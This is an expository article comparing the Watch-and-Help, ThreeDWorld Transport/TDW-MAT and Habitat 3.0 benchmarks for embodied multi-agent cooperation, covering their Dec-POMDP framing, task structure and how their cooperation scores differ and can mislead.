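# Benchmarks for embodied multi-agent cooperation: Watch-and-Help, ThreeDWorld Transport and Habitat 3.0 compared

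## The three benchmarks and the problem they pose

Benchmarks for embodied multi-agent cooperation are standard tests in which computer programs with simulated bodies carry out a physical task with each other or with a person. The task is usually a household chore, such as setting a table, putting away groceries or carrying scattered objects to one place. Three of the best-known simulated-home test beds appeared between 2020 and 2023: Watch-and-Help, the ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge and Habitat 3.0. They differ in what each agent can perceive, whether it has a partner and what it knows about that partner. The original ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge has a single agent, and a later extension, ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT), added cooperation.

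### Agents, simulators and benchmarks

An embodied agent is a program that perceives a real or simulated space from a body's position and acts in it by moving around and handling objects. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, a review of 13 research challenges, contrast such agents with programs for "passive" tasks. A program that labels photographs receives a series of independent images, and its answers don't affect the next image. An embodied agent changes what its camera shows when it turns left, and changes the room when it moves a plate. Saying that an agent "sees" a plate means only that it has received data about the plate, as a camera image or as an entry in a list of objects.

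The simulator is the software that tracks the state of the house, computes how each action changes it and sends each agent its sensor data. Researchers use simulators because training on real robots is expensive and carries safety risks (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *The ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge*). Simulators also let researchers choose which difficulties to keep. For example, many household simulators replace the control of individual joints with a single command such as "grab", so that researchers can concentrate on planning.

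A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, rules about what the agent may sense and do, and a score. Its designers normally hold back some homes for the final test, since an agent could otherwise do well by memorising where the walls are. Gan and colleagues, for example, built 15 houses, used ten for training and tested on the other five.

### The three benchmarks

A group centred on MIT posted Watch-and-Help, the first of the three benchmarks, online in October 2020 and published it at the ICLR machine-learning conference the following year. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Watch-And-Help*, built it on VirtualHome-Social, their multi-agent extension of the older household simulator VirtualHome. Alice, the main agent, is a planning program that comes with the simulator and has a chore to finish. Bob, the helper, is the agent under test and is not told what the chore is. In the Watch stage,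 Bob receives a recording of Alice doing the chore once. In the Help stage, the two work together in a different apartment, where Bob must help Alice reach the same goal in as few steps as possible. A person can also control Alice.

The ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge followed in 2021, from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, MIT and Stanford. It runs in ThreeDWorld (TDW), a general-purpose simulator in which objects respond to physics. Gan and colleagues put one robot with two jointed arms at a random spot in a house of six to eight rooms and gave it a list of objects to find and carry to a goal place, such as a bed. The robot can carry two objects at once, or more if it first finds a container. The arms move under simulated physics, so a grasp fails when the arm cannot reach, and a collision with furniture can knock the load to the floor. In VirtualHome, by contrast, a nearby object is attached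 to the agent or moved into position by an animation. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) later added a second agent, text messages and more kinds of object in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, and named the result TDW-MAT.

Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) developed Habitat 3.0 at Meta's FAIR laboratory. It is, strictly speaking, a simulator with two tasks, both of which pair a simulated Boston Dynamics Spot robot with a humanoid, or virtual person. In social navigation, the robot must find the humanoid in an unfamiliar home and then follow it at one to two metres. In social rearrangement, the two move two objects from known starting points to assigned places. Much of the engineering went into the humanoid, which has a jointed skeleton under a realistic body surface and walks with motion recorded from people. A real person can steer it with a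 keyboard and mouse or through a virtual-reality interface.

Xavier Puig is the first author of both Watch-and-Help and Habitat 3.0, and Antonio Torralba and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT worked on both Watch-and-Help and the transport challenge. The Watch-and-Help paper named two directions for future work, "online goal inference and direct communication between agents", and researchers had taken up both by the end of 2023. *NOPA* (2023) introduced Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper works out the goal while helping. Zhang and colleagues introduced Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH), which gives both agents the goal and lets them exchange text. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Peng, Shu and colleagues, 2024) continued this work with a challenge in which the partner may be in a wheelchair or unable to reach a high shelf. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a 2026 review, still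 counts Watch-and-Help as an important benchmark for practical reasoning about other minds.

### The decision problem

Well before any of the simulators existed, decision theorists had modelled this kind of situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Markov decision process describes one decision-maker in a changing world, where the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker receives incomplete information about the state, and "decentralised" means that several decision-makers each act on their own information. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) defines the model formally.

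Puig, Shu and colleagues give the example goal ON(plate, dinnertable):2 and ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1, which means two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Goals of this form specify classes of object, so any two plates will do. Suppose Alice starts in the kitchen and Bob in the bedroom, and for now both know the goal. The table is in the living room. One plate is on the kitchen counter, the other is in a closed kitchen cabinet, and the wine glass is on a bedroom shelf.

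The model allows any number of agents, but here there are two. A state is a complete description of the house at one moment, including where both agents are, what they hold, where every plate and glass is, and which cabinets are open. Even a toy version has many states. If each of the three objects could be in any of ten places and each agent in any of four rooms, there would be 10 × 10 × 10 × 4 × 4 = 16,000 states, without counting which cabinets are open.

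At each step, both agents act at the same time, each choosing from its own set of actions. The actions available to an agent depend on what it has just observed. In VirtualHome-Social, Alice can grab the plate on the counter because it is in sight, but she cannot yet grab the one in the cabinet. The appendices to the online version, *Watch-And-Help* (2020), give an average of 167 different actions per agent per step, so two agents have about 28,000 joint actions (pairs of one action from each agent).

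Each agent also receives its own observation. In the symbolic form that the built-in Alice uses, an observation covers the objects in the agent's room, except those inside closed containers. When Alice is in the kitchen, the observation includes the plate on the counter but not the hidden plate or the glass. In the model, O(o¹, o² | a¹, a², s′) is the probability that Alice receives observation o¹ and Bob receives o² after they have taken actions a¹ and a² and the house has reached state s′.

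The transition rule, P(s′ | s, a¹, a²), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the two agents' actions, a¹ and a². If Alice opens the cabinet while Bob picks up the glass, the next state contains both changes. If both reach for the same plate, at most one of them ends up holding it. Because the rule is probabilistic, it can also represent the failed grasps in ThreeDWorld.

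The whole team receives a single reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as the feature that separates the Dec-POMDP from the wider family of games in which each player has a separate reward. In the example, a simple reward would deduct a little for every step and add a bonus when two plates and a wine glass are on the table, no matter who carried them. The last part of the definition is the horizon, the number of steps after which the episode ends, which is 250 in Watch-and-Help. With a common reward and a deadline, the agents do best to divide the work. If Alice and Bob both walk to the kitchen for the same plate, the wasted steps lower their shared reward.

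A solution to the problem is a joint policy, which gives each agent a rule for choosing its next action from the history of its own observations. The history matters because the latest observation often leaves out information the agent needs. For example, once Alice has walked out of the kitchen, her current observation no longer includes the plate on the counter.

Planning becomes far harder when each agent has only its own observations. Bernstein and colleagues compared how hard it is to compute the best plan over a limited number of steps. For one agent that sees the whole state, a computer can find the plan in polynomial time, which in practice means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. For one agent with partial observation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient method probably does not exist. For two or more agents with separate observations, it is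 complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This proves that no polynomial-time method exists, and the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time.

Their proof uses a game in which each of two agents learns the position of one square in a large grid and must name a tile for it. The team avoids a penalty only if the two answers could belong to one valid tiling of the grid. The difficulty is that neither agent knows which square the other has, so each needs a rule that fits the partner's rule for every possible pair of squares. Alice faces a small version of this problem at the kitchen counter. Whether she should search the cabinets for a second plate or look for the glass depends on what Bob has found, which she has not seen.

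The theorem concerns the worst case and the best possible pair of policies, written for both agents in advance, so it does not measure how hard the benchmarks are. Watch-and-Help and social rearrangement test only one of the two agents. If the partner follows a fixed and known rule, the tested agent can treat it as part of the environment and faces the easier single-agent problem. But the partner's rule is usually unknown, which makes the problem hard again. Bob does not know Alice's goal, and the test partners in Habitat 3.0 include humanoids that the robot never encountered in training.

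Some of the tasks also fit the model better than others. The original transport challenge has only one agent, so it is an ordinary partially observable problem. Social navigation has a robot and a humanoid, but they are not a team, because the humanoid walks to randomly chosen points and has no goal that depends on the robot keeping up. In Watch-and-Help, the agents have a common goal that only Alice knows. The task can still fit the model if the goal is treated as a hidden part of the state and the recording of Alice as Bob's first evidence about it. Social rearrangement, C-WAH and TDW-MAT come closest to the standard case because they have two agents that both know the goal.

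### Shared observation, pooled observation and messages

Suppose Bob carries the wine glass into the living room while Alice is there. Alice sees the glass in his hand and can stop looking for one, even though Bob has sent her no message. This is shared observation, where each agent in a house can see, from its own viewpoint, its partner and the changes the partner makes. If Alice had still been in the kitchen, she would not have seen Bob bring the glass in, and might later have searched the bedroom for a glass that was already on the table.

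Watch-and-Help and Habitat 3.0 leave the agents to coordinate in this way, although Habitat 3.0 helps the robot by giving it the humanoid's relative distance and heading. In social navigation, the robot receives these at every moment, even when a wall stands between the two. Information like this, which the simulator supplies and an agent's own sensors could not, is called privileged information. In social rearrangement, however, Puig, Undersander and colleagues withhold the humanoid's actions, intentions and complete state from the robot.

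Pooled observation removes the separation. A single controller receives the sensor data from both bodies and directs them both. It sees the kitchen and the bedroom at once, so it sends the body in the bedroom for the glass and the body in the kitchen for the plates. It never has to guess what a partner knows, because it makes all the decisions itself. The term "shared observations" can mislead here. Zhang and colleagues use it to describe the input to the Multi-Agent Transformer, a centralised program of this kind that they include among their comparisons. They mean pooled data, not two agents being in the same room.

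A message is an action by which one agent sends symbols or text to another. For example, Bob might write from the bedroom, "The wine glass is here and I will bring it." This tells the other agent a fact it can't see from another room and an intention that no camera could show. Unlike a pooled camera feed, a message contains only what the sender chose to include, and it may be out of date by the time the other agent acts on it. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the model, each agent can act physically or send a message, and it observes what its sensors deliver and what its teammates have sent.

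If agents can report everything they observe instantly and without penalty, they all end up with the same information, so exchanging messages is almost the same as pooling observations. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that the planning problem for such a team is PSPACE-complete, the same class as for a single agent with partial observation. The distinction matters again when messages carry a penalty. The usual formal extension, the Dec-POMDP-Com, adds a set of possible messages and a function that gives the penalty for each. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes an agent incurring this penalty when it broadcasts a message, which all the others receive as an extra observation. In C-WAH and TDW-MAT, sending a message takes time. While Bob writes about the glass, he isn't carrying it, so the message is worth sending only if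 it saves the team more steps than it uses.

The table lists the three benchmarks in order of appearance, followed by the two versions with text messages.

| Benchmark | Year | Simulator | Agents | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-and-Help | 2020 | VirtualHome-Social | 2 (main agent and helper) | Infer a goal from one demonstration, then help to reach it in another apartment |
| ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge | 2021 | ThreeDWorld | 1 | Find scattered objects and carry them to a goal place |
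| Habitat 3.0 | 2023 | Habitat 3.0 | 2 (robot and humanoid) | Social navigation: find and follow a person. Social rearrangement: move two objects together |
| C-WAH | 2023 | VirtualHome-Social | 2 | Do a household chore whose goal both agents know |
| TDW-MAT | 2023 | ThreeDWorld | 2 | Find scattered objects and carry them to a goal place together |

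## What the tasks require, and whether they need two agents

All of these tasks except social navigation are forms of rearrangement, in which the agents succeed by moving misplaced objects to the right places. The tasks differ in how many objects there are and how hard they are to find and carry.

| Benchmark | Goal | Time limit | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-and-Help | 2 to 8 predicates from a list of 30 | 250 steps | Two sets of 100 tasks |
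| C-WAH | 3 to 5 subgoals | 250 steps | 10 episodes |
| ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge | 6 to 8 objects | 1,000 steps | 100 tasks in 5 houses |
| TDW-MAT | 10 objects | 3,000 frames | 24 episodes in 6 scenes |
| Social rearrangement (Habitat 3.0) | 2 objects | A maximum number of steps | 10 homes |

The time limits are not comparable because the benchmarks use different units. In Watch-and-Help, a step is one action, such as opening a fridge or walking one metre. TDW-MAT counts frames, the short increments in which the simulation advances, and every action takes several frames.

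### Household chores in Watch-and-Help

Suppose Alice wants two apples and one juice in the fridge, written as IN(apple, fridge):2 and IN(juice, fridge):1. At the start of the Help stage, she knows which objects exist but not where they are, and she treats every location as equally likely. To search a closed cabinet, she has to walk to it and open it. Once she finds an apple, she grabs it, walks to the fridge, opens the door and puts the apple in. Meanwhile, Bob can take the same kinds of action in another room. The episode succeeds as soon as every predicate holds, whoever carried the objects, and fails if time runs out first.

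The 30 predicates in *Watch-And-Help* belong to five activities: setting a dinner table, putting away groceries, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading a book with snacks or drinks. Each of the 1,011 training tasks takes its goal from a single activity. Goals in the first test set also come from a single activity, but they use combinations of predicates that the helper did not see in training. Goals in the second test set mix two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Two of the simulator's seven apartments appear only in the Help stage of the tests.

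Of the 30 predicates, 28 concern only where an object is. The other two, which the appendices to *Watch-And-Help* list under reading, are HOLD(Alice, book) and SIT(Alice, sofa). Bob can put juice on the coffee table for Alice, but only she can satisfy these two. Both later versions of the benchmark leave them out. C-WAH replaces reading with "Prepare afternoon tea", which consists of the five snack and drink predicates from the reading list. Online Watch-And-Help, the version in *NOPA*, has an activity called "get snacks" and defines all its goals by the target locations of objects. In both versions, either agent could do any part of the chore.

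### Finding and carrying objects in ThreeDWorld

Goals in the ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge also consist of object types with counts, but all the objects go to one piece of furniture. The robot has two arms that end in magnets. It can move forward half a metre, turn by 15 degrees, go to an object and grasp it, put an object into a container, or drop what it holds. It receives a colour image, a depth image and an image that labels objects by type, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise them.

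The containers are optional tools. In Gan and colleagues' set-up, each room has a 25% chance of holding one. If the rooms are independent, about 18% of six-room houses and 10% of eight-room houses have no container. Fetching a container takes time, so the robot benefits only if using it saves enough trips.

Gan and colleagues tested five agents on 20 tasks in each of the five unfamiliar houses. The first, "Pure RL", used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A single neural network, trained on 10 million frames, chose every action. During training, it received rewards for finding objects, grasping them, loading them into a container and dropping them at the destination.

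The other four agents were hierarchical planners. Fixed rules chose the current subgoal, and a lower level worked out the actions. By default the robot explored, picking up a container if it found one. Once it had found a container, or had used 20% of its steps, it started collecting any target objects it found. After 90% of its steps it headed for the destination with whatever it was carrying. A robot without a container made a delivery whenever it held two objects. The four planners differed in how they explored, as the table shows. The transport rate is the share of the listed objects that the robot delivers within 1,000 steps.

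| Agent | How it explores | Average transport rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure RL | One trained network chooses every action of the task | 0.12 |
| RL Exploration | A trained network chooses each exploring movement | 0.33 |
| Frontier Exploration | The planner walks to a random point in an unexplored area | 0.50 |
| Active Exploration | A trained network picks points that reveal more of the map | 0.51 |
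| Semantic Exploration | A trained network picks points likely to reveal useful objects | 0.52 |

Even the best agent delivered only about half of its objects, or three to four per task. It worked alone, so coordination cannot explain the low score. The physical simulation explains at least part of it, because failed grasps and dropped loads use up steps. The robot cannot grasp an object within reach if the object is out of view or something blocks the direct path to it. After a failed grasp it has to move and try again, and after a collision it may have to find and pick up its whole load again.

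The comparison between RL Exploration and Frontier Exploration supports the same conclusion. Both agents followed the same rules for choosing subgoals. The RL agent was good at exploring, but Gan and colleagues observed that it failed to grasp objects and often hit obstacles. Its transport rate was 17 points lower than that of Frontier Exploration, which picked exploration points at random and walked to each by the shortest path. Training a network to pick better points barely helped. Gan and colleagues suggest this was because the test houses had quite different layouts from the training houses and the networks' maps contained little information about physics.

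They did not run the same tasks with the physics switched off, so their results don't show how much of the difficulty came from physics rather than from searching a large house in limited time. For Pure RL, they also blame the length of the task and the rarity of rewards. In TDW-MAT, agents normally also have to recognise objects from camera images, which makes the task harder. Zhang and colleagues adapted the Frontier Exploration planner to TDW-MAT and ran it alone. It delivered 43% of the targets using its own trained object detector, and 50% when the simulator supplied perfect labels.

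### How many trips a container or a partner saves

TDW-MAT replaces the magnetic robot with a humanoid and has two kinds of task. In one, the agents collect food, such as apples and burgers, using bowls, plates and tea trays as containers. In the other, they collect small belongings, such as pens and purses, using baskets. Each episode has ten target objects and two to five containers. The objects are in plausible places, so food is more likely to be in a kitchen. Searching also takes longer than in C-WAH. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which tests a new planning method on both benchmarks, notes that an agent in TDW-MAT must turn in a full circle to see a whole room, which takes 24 turns of 15 degrees each.

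The carrying rules are simple enough that we can work out how much a container or a partner can save. An agent has two hands, and each can hold one target or one container. A container holds three targets. To load it, the agent must have the container in one hand and the target in the other. The agent loses the container after delivering it.

One agent using only its hands carries two targets at a time, so ten targets take five trips. With a container, it can carry four targets, three in the container and one in its free hand. With two containers, it can therefore move all ten targets in three trips, carrying four on each of the first two trips and the last two by hand. Every episode has at least two containers, so this plan is always possible in principle.

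Two agents without containers share the five loads, and the busier one makes three trips. By this count, a lone agent with containers finishes in the same number of rounds. Two agents with a container each can deliver eight targets on their first trips and the last two on their second, so when containers are used, adding a partner cuts the number of rounds from three to two.

Trips differ in length, and containers take time to fetch. In a log that Zhang and colleagues print from one episode, Alice set out for a plastic basket at frame 585 and turned to her first target at frame 880. She loaded an iPod, a purse and a pen, started for the bed at frame 1,131, and had delivered them by frame 1,313. The round took up to 728 frames, nearly a quarter of the time limit, and about 40% of that went on getting the basket. Three rounds of this length would take a lone agent almost 2,200 frames. That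 leaves about 800 for finding everything, so finishing alone looks possible, but with little time to spare.

### Two objects in known places

Social rearrangement in Habitat 3.0 is a much smaller task. The robot receives the coordinates of both objects, so it doesn't have to search for them, and each object starts on an open surface, so it doesn't have to open cabinets. It still has to find its way through an unfamiliar home with several rooms, pick up an object, carry it and put it down without getting in the humanoid's way. The episode ends when both objects are in place or the steps run out.

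With two objects and two agents, the only choice in dividing the work is who takes which object. The agents have no discoveries about object locations to share, but the robot doesn't know which object the humanoid intends to take.

One training set-up in Puig and colleagues' experiments shows how little the task depends on both agents acting. It has four kinds of simulated partner: two that each move one particular object, one that moves both and one that moves neither. The robot has to do the whole job when its partner moves neither object, but the job gets done even if the robot stands still when its partner moves both.

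### Divisible and interdependent tasks

A task is divisible when its goal breaks down into parts that a single agent can complete. It is interdependent when at least one necessary step works only if two agents act together. All the rearrangement tasks described so far are divisible. An agent that can put one apple in the fridge can go back for the second, and then for the juice. A partner saves time, but one agent could in principle finish the whole task. (In the reading activity of Watch-and-Help, that agent has to be Alice.)

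The results for agents working alone support this where the time limit is generous. In the mixed-activity test set of Watch-and-Help, Alice finished 95.4% of the tasks on her own. In C-WAH, a planner of the same kind needed 111 steps on average, less than half of the 250 allowed. When Zhang and colleagues paired it with a copy of itself, the average fell to 75 steps. An even split of the work with no wasted steps would have taken about 56.

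The time limit can make a partner necessary. In TDW-MAT, the planner delivered 43% of the targets alone and 61% with a second copy of itself. If a house is so large that one agent cannot carry everything in 3,000 frames, a complete delivery requires two. But the second agent contributes only extra labour. No single grasp or delivery depends on what the partner does at that moment, and two agents that ignored each other would probably still deliver more than one agent alone.

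Carrying a sofa is different because one person cannot start the job and leave the rest for later. *A Cordial Sync* (Jain, Weihs and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a task, FurnMove, in the household simulator AI2-THOR. Two agents start with a piece of furniture lifted between them and must move it through a living room to a target. Each sees the room only through its own camera, and they can exchange small amounts of data at every step. The furniture moves only if both agents agree on the direction.

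Each agent has 13 actions: four for moving itself or waiting, four for walking with the furniture, four for shifting the furniture while both agents stay put, and one for rotating it. Of the 169 joint actions (13 × 13), only 16, or 9.5%, are compatible, whichever way the agents are facing. With three agents, the share falls to 2.1%. Jain and colleagues compare this with FurnLift, an earlier task in which two agents find a television and lift it together. The agents in FurnLift also depend on each other, but only in the last step. Until then each agent moves freely, and at least 64% of joint actions are always valid.

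Such tight coupling creates a problem that rarely matters in a divisible task. Suppose the agents can carry the sofa past a coffee table on the left or the right. Agents trained by reinforcement learning choose partly at random. If each independently picks left or right with equal probability, they disagree half the time and the sofa doesn't move. The probability of a joint action is the product p(a¹) × q(a²), and no such product can give "both left" and "both right" a probability of one half each. In Watch-and-Help, by contrast, Alice can usually open a cabinet whatever Bob does in the next room.

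Jain and colleagues solve this by having the agents choose a joint strategy first. Each agent prepares several alternative sets of action probabilities. Both then use the data they have exchanged to calculate a probability for each alternative, and pick one using a shared stream of random numbers. Because the calculation and the random numbers are the same for both, they always pick the same alternative, such as "go left", without a central controller. Jain and colleagues also changed the training to favour compatible pairs of actions. The resulting agents completed 58% of the test episodes, compared with 33% for an earlier design that also allowed communication.

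Before any of the three benchmarks appeared, Jain and colleagues had criticised existing tasks in which agents divide the work at the start and then carry on almost independently. The criticism fits social rearrangement, where the agents need to decide only who takes which object. It fits Watch-and-Help and TDW-MAT less well, because agents there keep finding new objects and may need to change the division as they go. FurnMove also tests only part of cooperation, since its agents must signal constantly to agree on each quarter-metre move but do not need a long-range plan for who should search which room.

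### The case for optional help

A household robot would seldom face a chore that strictly needs two agents. Most people can set their own table but would still be glad of help. *Watch-And-Help* starts from this kind of help, citing research which found that children recognise other people's goals and help them from an early age. A benchmark limited to tasks that need two agents, such as moving heavy furniture, would leave out most of the help people give each other at home.

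When one agent can finish the task alone, researchers can also measure how much a partner adds by comparing runs with and without one. In Habitat 3.0, 30 people did the rearrangement task alone and with each of two versions of the robot. They averaged 1,253 steps alone, and 937 and 1,015 with the two versions, which is 25% and 19% fewer. In FurnMove, a lone agent cannot move the furniture, so researchers can only compare one team with another.

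The same comparison can show when a helper does harm. In the mixed-activity tasks of Watch-and-Help, Alice's success rate fell from 95.4% alone to 88.6% with the planning-based helper, which often misjudged her goal. On an interdependent task, a harmful partner would be harder to tell from a useless one, because the team fails either way.

Whether help is optional can also depend on who is being helped. *Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents a challenge with partners who use a wheelchair or cannot reach a high shelf as a test of social intelligence. This challenge falls between tasks where help is optional and tasks where it is required, because an able-bodied agent could take a box down from the shelf alone, but the partner could not. The helper has to work out which parts of the chore the partner can't manage. Du and colleagues argue that people can tell who needs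 help without communicating, and that this is hard for AI.

A comparison with a lone agent is informative only if that agent is as capable as each member of the team. With GPT-4o mini, a small language model, Seo and colleagues' best pair of agents finished C-WAH tasks in about 43 steps on average, less than half the 111 steps the older planner needed alone. Adding a second agent would normally halve the time at most, so some of the gain probably comes from better planning by each agent, which would also have helped an agent working alone.

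## How the benchmarks score cooperation

The main scores in all these benchmarks depend on how much the team finishes and how long it takes, regardless of which agent does the work. Because the formulas differ, the same time saving can appear as 49%, 0.95 or 195%.

### Success, speedup and reward in Watch-and-Help

*Watch-And-Help* uses three scores. One is the success rate, the share of episodes in which every predicate holds within the 250-step limit. It gives no partial credit, so a team that places seven of eight objects fails the episode.

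Speedup compares the length of the joint episode with the length of the episode when Alice works alone:

speedup = L(Alice alone) / L(Alice and Bob) − 1

A speedup of zero means Bob made no difference. Finishing in half the steps gives 1, and taking twice as many gives −0.5. The score is always above −1 and has no fixed maximum.

The success rate can fall even when the speedup is positive. In the mixed-activity tasks, the planning-based helper made Alice fail more often, yet the average speedup was 0.21. The third score, the cumulative reward, combines the two. A team loses 0.004 for every step and gains 1 when it reaches the goal, so a success at step T scores 1 − 0.004T. A failure uses all 250 steps and scores −1, while a success on the last step scores 0, so no episode scores between −1 and 0.

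The average reward equals the success rate minus 0.004 times the mean episode length, with failures counted as 250 steps. One percentage point of success is therefore worth 2.5 steps. The helper that lowered Alice's success rate by 6.8 points would have needed to shorten the average episode by 17 steps to leave the reward unchanged.

### Transport rate and efficiency improvement

The transport rate measures the fraction of target objects a team delivers in a fixed time, rather than the time it needs to finish a fixed job. The limit is 1,000 steps in the original challenge by Gan and colleagues. The rate runs from 0 to 1, so in TDW-MAT, which has ten targets, each delivery adds 0.1. A team that delivers everything halfway through the episode scores the same as one that finishes in the last frame.

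To measure what a partner adds, Zhang and colleagues calculate an efficiency improvement. They take the difference between the solo and joint results and divide it by the larger of the two. In C-WAH the result is the number of steps, and a team that is faster than the lone agent gets

efficiency improvement = (solo steps − joint steps) / solo steps

TDW-MAT measures the transport rate. A better team has a higher rate, so the improvement is the increase divided by the joint rate instead of the solo rate. When a second planner raised the rate from 0.43 to 0.61, the improvement was 0.18 / 0.61, or about 29%. Most readers would expect "improvement" to mean the increase divided by the solo rate, which is 42%.

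Zhang and colleagues chose to divide by the larger value for numerical stability, because dividing by the solo rate would give enormous percentages whenever a lone agent delivered almost nothing. Their choice keeps the score between −100% and 100%, but if the lone agent delivers nothing, the improvement is 100% whether the team delivers one object or all ten.

### Relative efficiency in Habitat 3.0

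In social rearrangement, an episode succeeds if both objects are in place within the step limit. Puig and colleagues also report how often the robot and the humanoid collide, and what share of the objects the robot moved. A collision does not seem to count as a failure. One robot succeeded in 98.5% of episodes with its training partner and collided with it in 12%, so some successful episodes must have included a collision.

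Relative efficiency is their score for the time a partner saves. The printed formula is

relative efficiency = L(human alone) / max(L(joint), E)

where E is the maximum number of steps. The next sentence in the paper gives an example in which a team that needs half the steps of the humanoid alone scores 200%.

The formula and the example do not agree. An episode stops at E, so the joint length never exceeds E, and the larger of the two is always E. Suppose the limit is 1,500 steps, the humanoid alone takes 1,000 and the team takes 500. The formula gives 1,000 / 1,500, or 67%, but the example requires 200%. The robot's behaviour has no effect on the result, so the formula would also give 67% if the team took 900 steps, or if the robot got in the way and the team took 1,400.

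The published results fit the example. If the solo run has the same limit, the printed formula cannot give more than 100%, but Puig and colleagues report values as high as 159.2%. Their tests with people show that this part of the study used a plain ratio. Participants averaged 1,253.17 steps alone and 936.60 with one version of the robot, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the reported relative efficiency of 133.8%. The 123.46% reported for the other robot also matches a plain ratio.

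The appendix explains that relative efficiency in the automated tests is calculated for each episode, but it does not correct the formula. *Habitat-Baselines*, the guide to Habitat's training code, gives sample values for the social navigation measures and commands for social rearrangement, but no formula for relative efficiency. Most likely, "max" is a misprint for "min". Taking the smaller of L(joint) and E would give the plain ratio and count a run that never finishes as E steps.

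### Finding and following a person

Social navigation uses different scores because its robot and humanoid have no shared task to finish. Finding success is 1 if the robot gets within one to two metres of the humanoid, facing it (with the humanoid within 60 degrees of straight ahead), before time runs out.

The path-weighted score also takes speed into account. Let p be the number of steps the robot took, and l the number that an ideal robot would need if it had a map and knew the humanoid's whole route in advance. Puig and colleagues compute l by placing points along the route and finding the earliest one that the robot could have reached before the humanoid. The score is

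path-weighted success = S × l / max(l, p)

where S is the finding success. If the ideal robot needs 100 steps and the tested one takes 160, the score is 100 / 160, or 0.625. Here the "max" makes sense, since it stops the score from rising above 1.

The following rate is w / max(E − l, w), where w is the number of steps the robot spends at the right distance and facing the humanoid, E is the length of the episode in steps, and l is the number of steps an ideal robot needs before it can start following. If E = 1,500 and l = 100, an ideal robot could follow for 1,400 steps, so a robot that follows for 700 scores 0.5. The collision rate is the share of episodes that end with the robot hitting the humanoid.

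The last two scores are linked, because a collision ends the episode but doesn't change the divisor of the following rate. A robot that finds the humanoid at step 100, follows it perfectly and bumps into it at step 800 scores only 0.5 for following. This helps explain why a hand-written program with access to the map had a following rate of only 0.51. It found the humanoid in every episode and scored 0.97 for path-weighted success, but its collision rate was 0.52.

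The following rate depends heavily on the divisor. In the sample output in *Habitat-Baselines*, the same trained robot has a following rate of 0.43 over the whole episode and 0.64 after the first encounter. The published formula uses a different divisor from both, E − l.

### One saving of time on every scale

In C-WAH, a planner working alone averaged 111 steps, and a pair of language-model agents averaged 57. Part of that reduction may come from better planning by each agent. The table lists both averages as if they came from a single task with a 250-step limit.

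| Score | Formula | Solo 111 steps, joint 57 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of episodes finished in time | 100% in both cases | 0 to 100% |
| Transport rate | Share of objects delivered by the limit | 1 in both cases | 0 to 1 |
| Cumulative reward | 1 − 0.004 × steps, or −1 for a failure | 0.56 solo, 0.77 joint | −1 to 1 |
| Efficiency improvement | (solo − joint) / the larger of the two | 49% | −100% to 100% |
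| Speedup | solo / joint − 1 | 0.95 | Above −1, no fixed maximum |
| Relative efficiency, plain ratio | solo / joint | 195% | Above 0, no fixed maximum |
| Relative efficiency, as printed | solo / max(joint, limit) | 44% | 0 to 100% |

Speedup is the plain form of relative efficiency minus 1, so a relative efficiency of 195% is a speedup of 0.95. For a faster team, an efficiency improvement e converts to a speedup of e / (1 − e). An improvement of 49% and a speedup of 0.95 therefore describe equally good teams, although the second looks almost twice as large.

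### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Converting published averages from one score to another is risky because the result can depend on both the score and whether it is calculated before or after averaging. Suppose a lone agent takes 100 steps on each of two tasks. With a helper, the first task takes 50 steps and the second takes 200. The speedups are 1 and −0.5, which average to 0.25, so the helper appears useful. But the total rises from 200 steps to 250, and the speedup calculated from the average lengths is −0.2, so the helper appears harmful. The efficiency improvements are 50% and −50%, which average to zero, so the helper appears to make no difference.

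This problem shows up in the reported results for the TDW-MAT food tasks. A team of one planner and one language-model agent had an average transport rate of 0.79 and an efficiency improvement of 39%. Two language-model agents had a higher transport rate, 0.82, but a lower improvement, 38%. Both teams have the same solo baseline of 0.49, so calculating the improvement from the average rates would give 38% for the first team and 40% for the second. Zhang and colleagues probably averaged the improvement over individual episodes instead.

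Puig and colleagues used both methods. In the automated tests, they ran each episode with and without the robot and computed a ratio for each episode. They could not do this with people, who get better at an episode when they repeat it. Instead, they fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between participants and homes, then divided the estimated average for working alone by the estimated average with the robot. Their relative efficiencies for simulated and human partners are therefore not strictly comparable.

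### Parallel work without coordination

Suppose a lone agent needs 57 steps to carry three plates from the kitchen to the table and another 54 to fetch two glasses from the bedroom, for a total of 111. If Alice starts in the kitchen and Bob in the bedroom, and each ignores the other and takes the nearest objects first, Bob finishes at step 54 and Alice at step 57. The episode then ends before either has a reason to enter the other's room.

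In a second team, both agents start in the kitchen. Bob sees Alice reach for the plates, works out that she will take all of them, and goes to the bedroom for the glasses. This team also finishes at step 57. Only the second team coordinated, but every score in the table is the same for both teams, as would be any other score that depends only on the solo and joint times.

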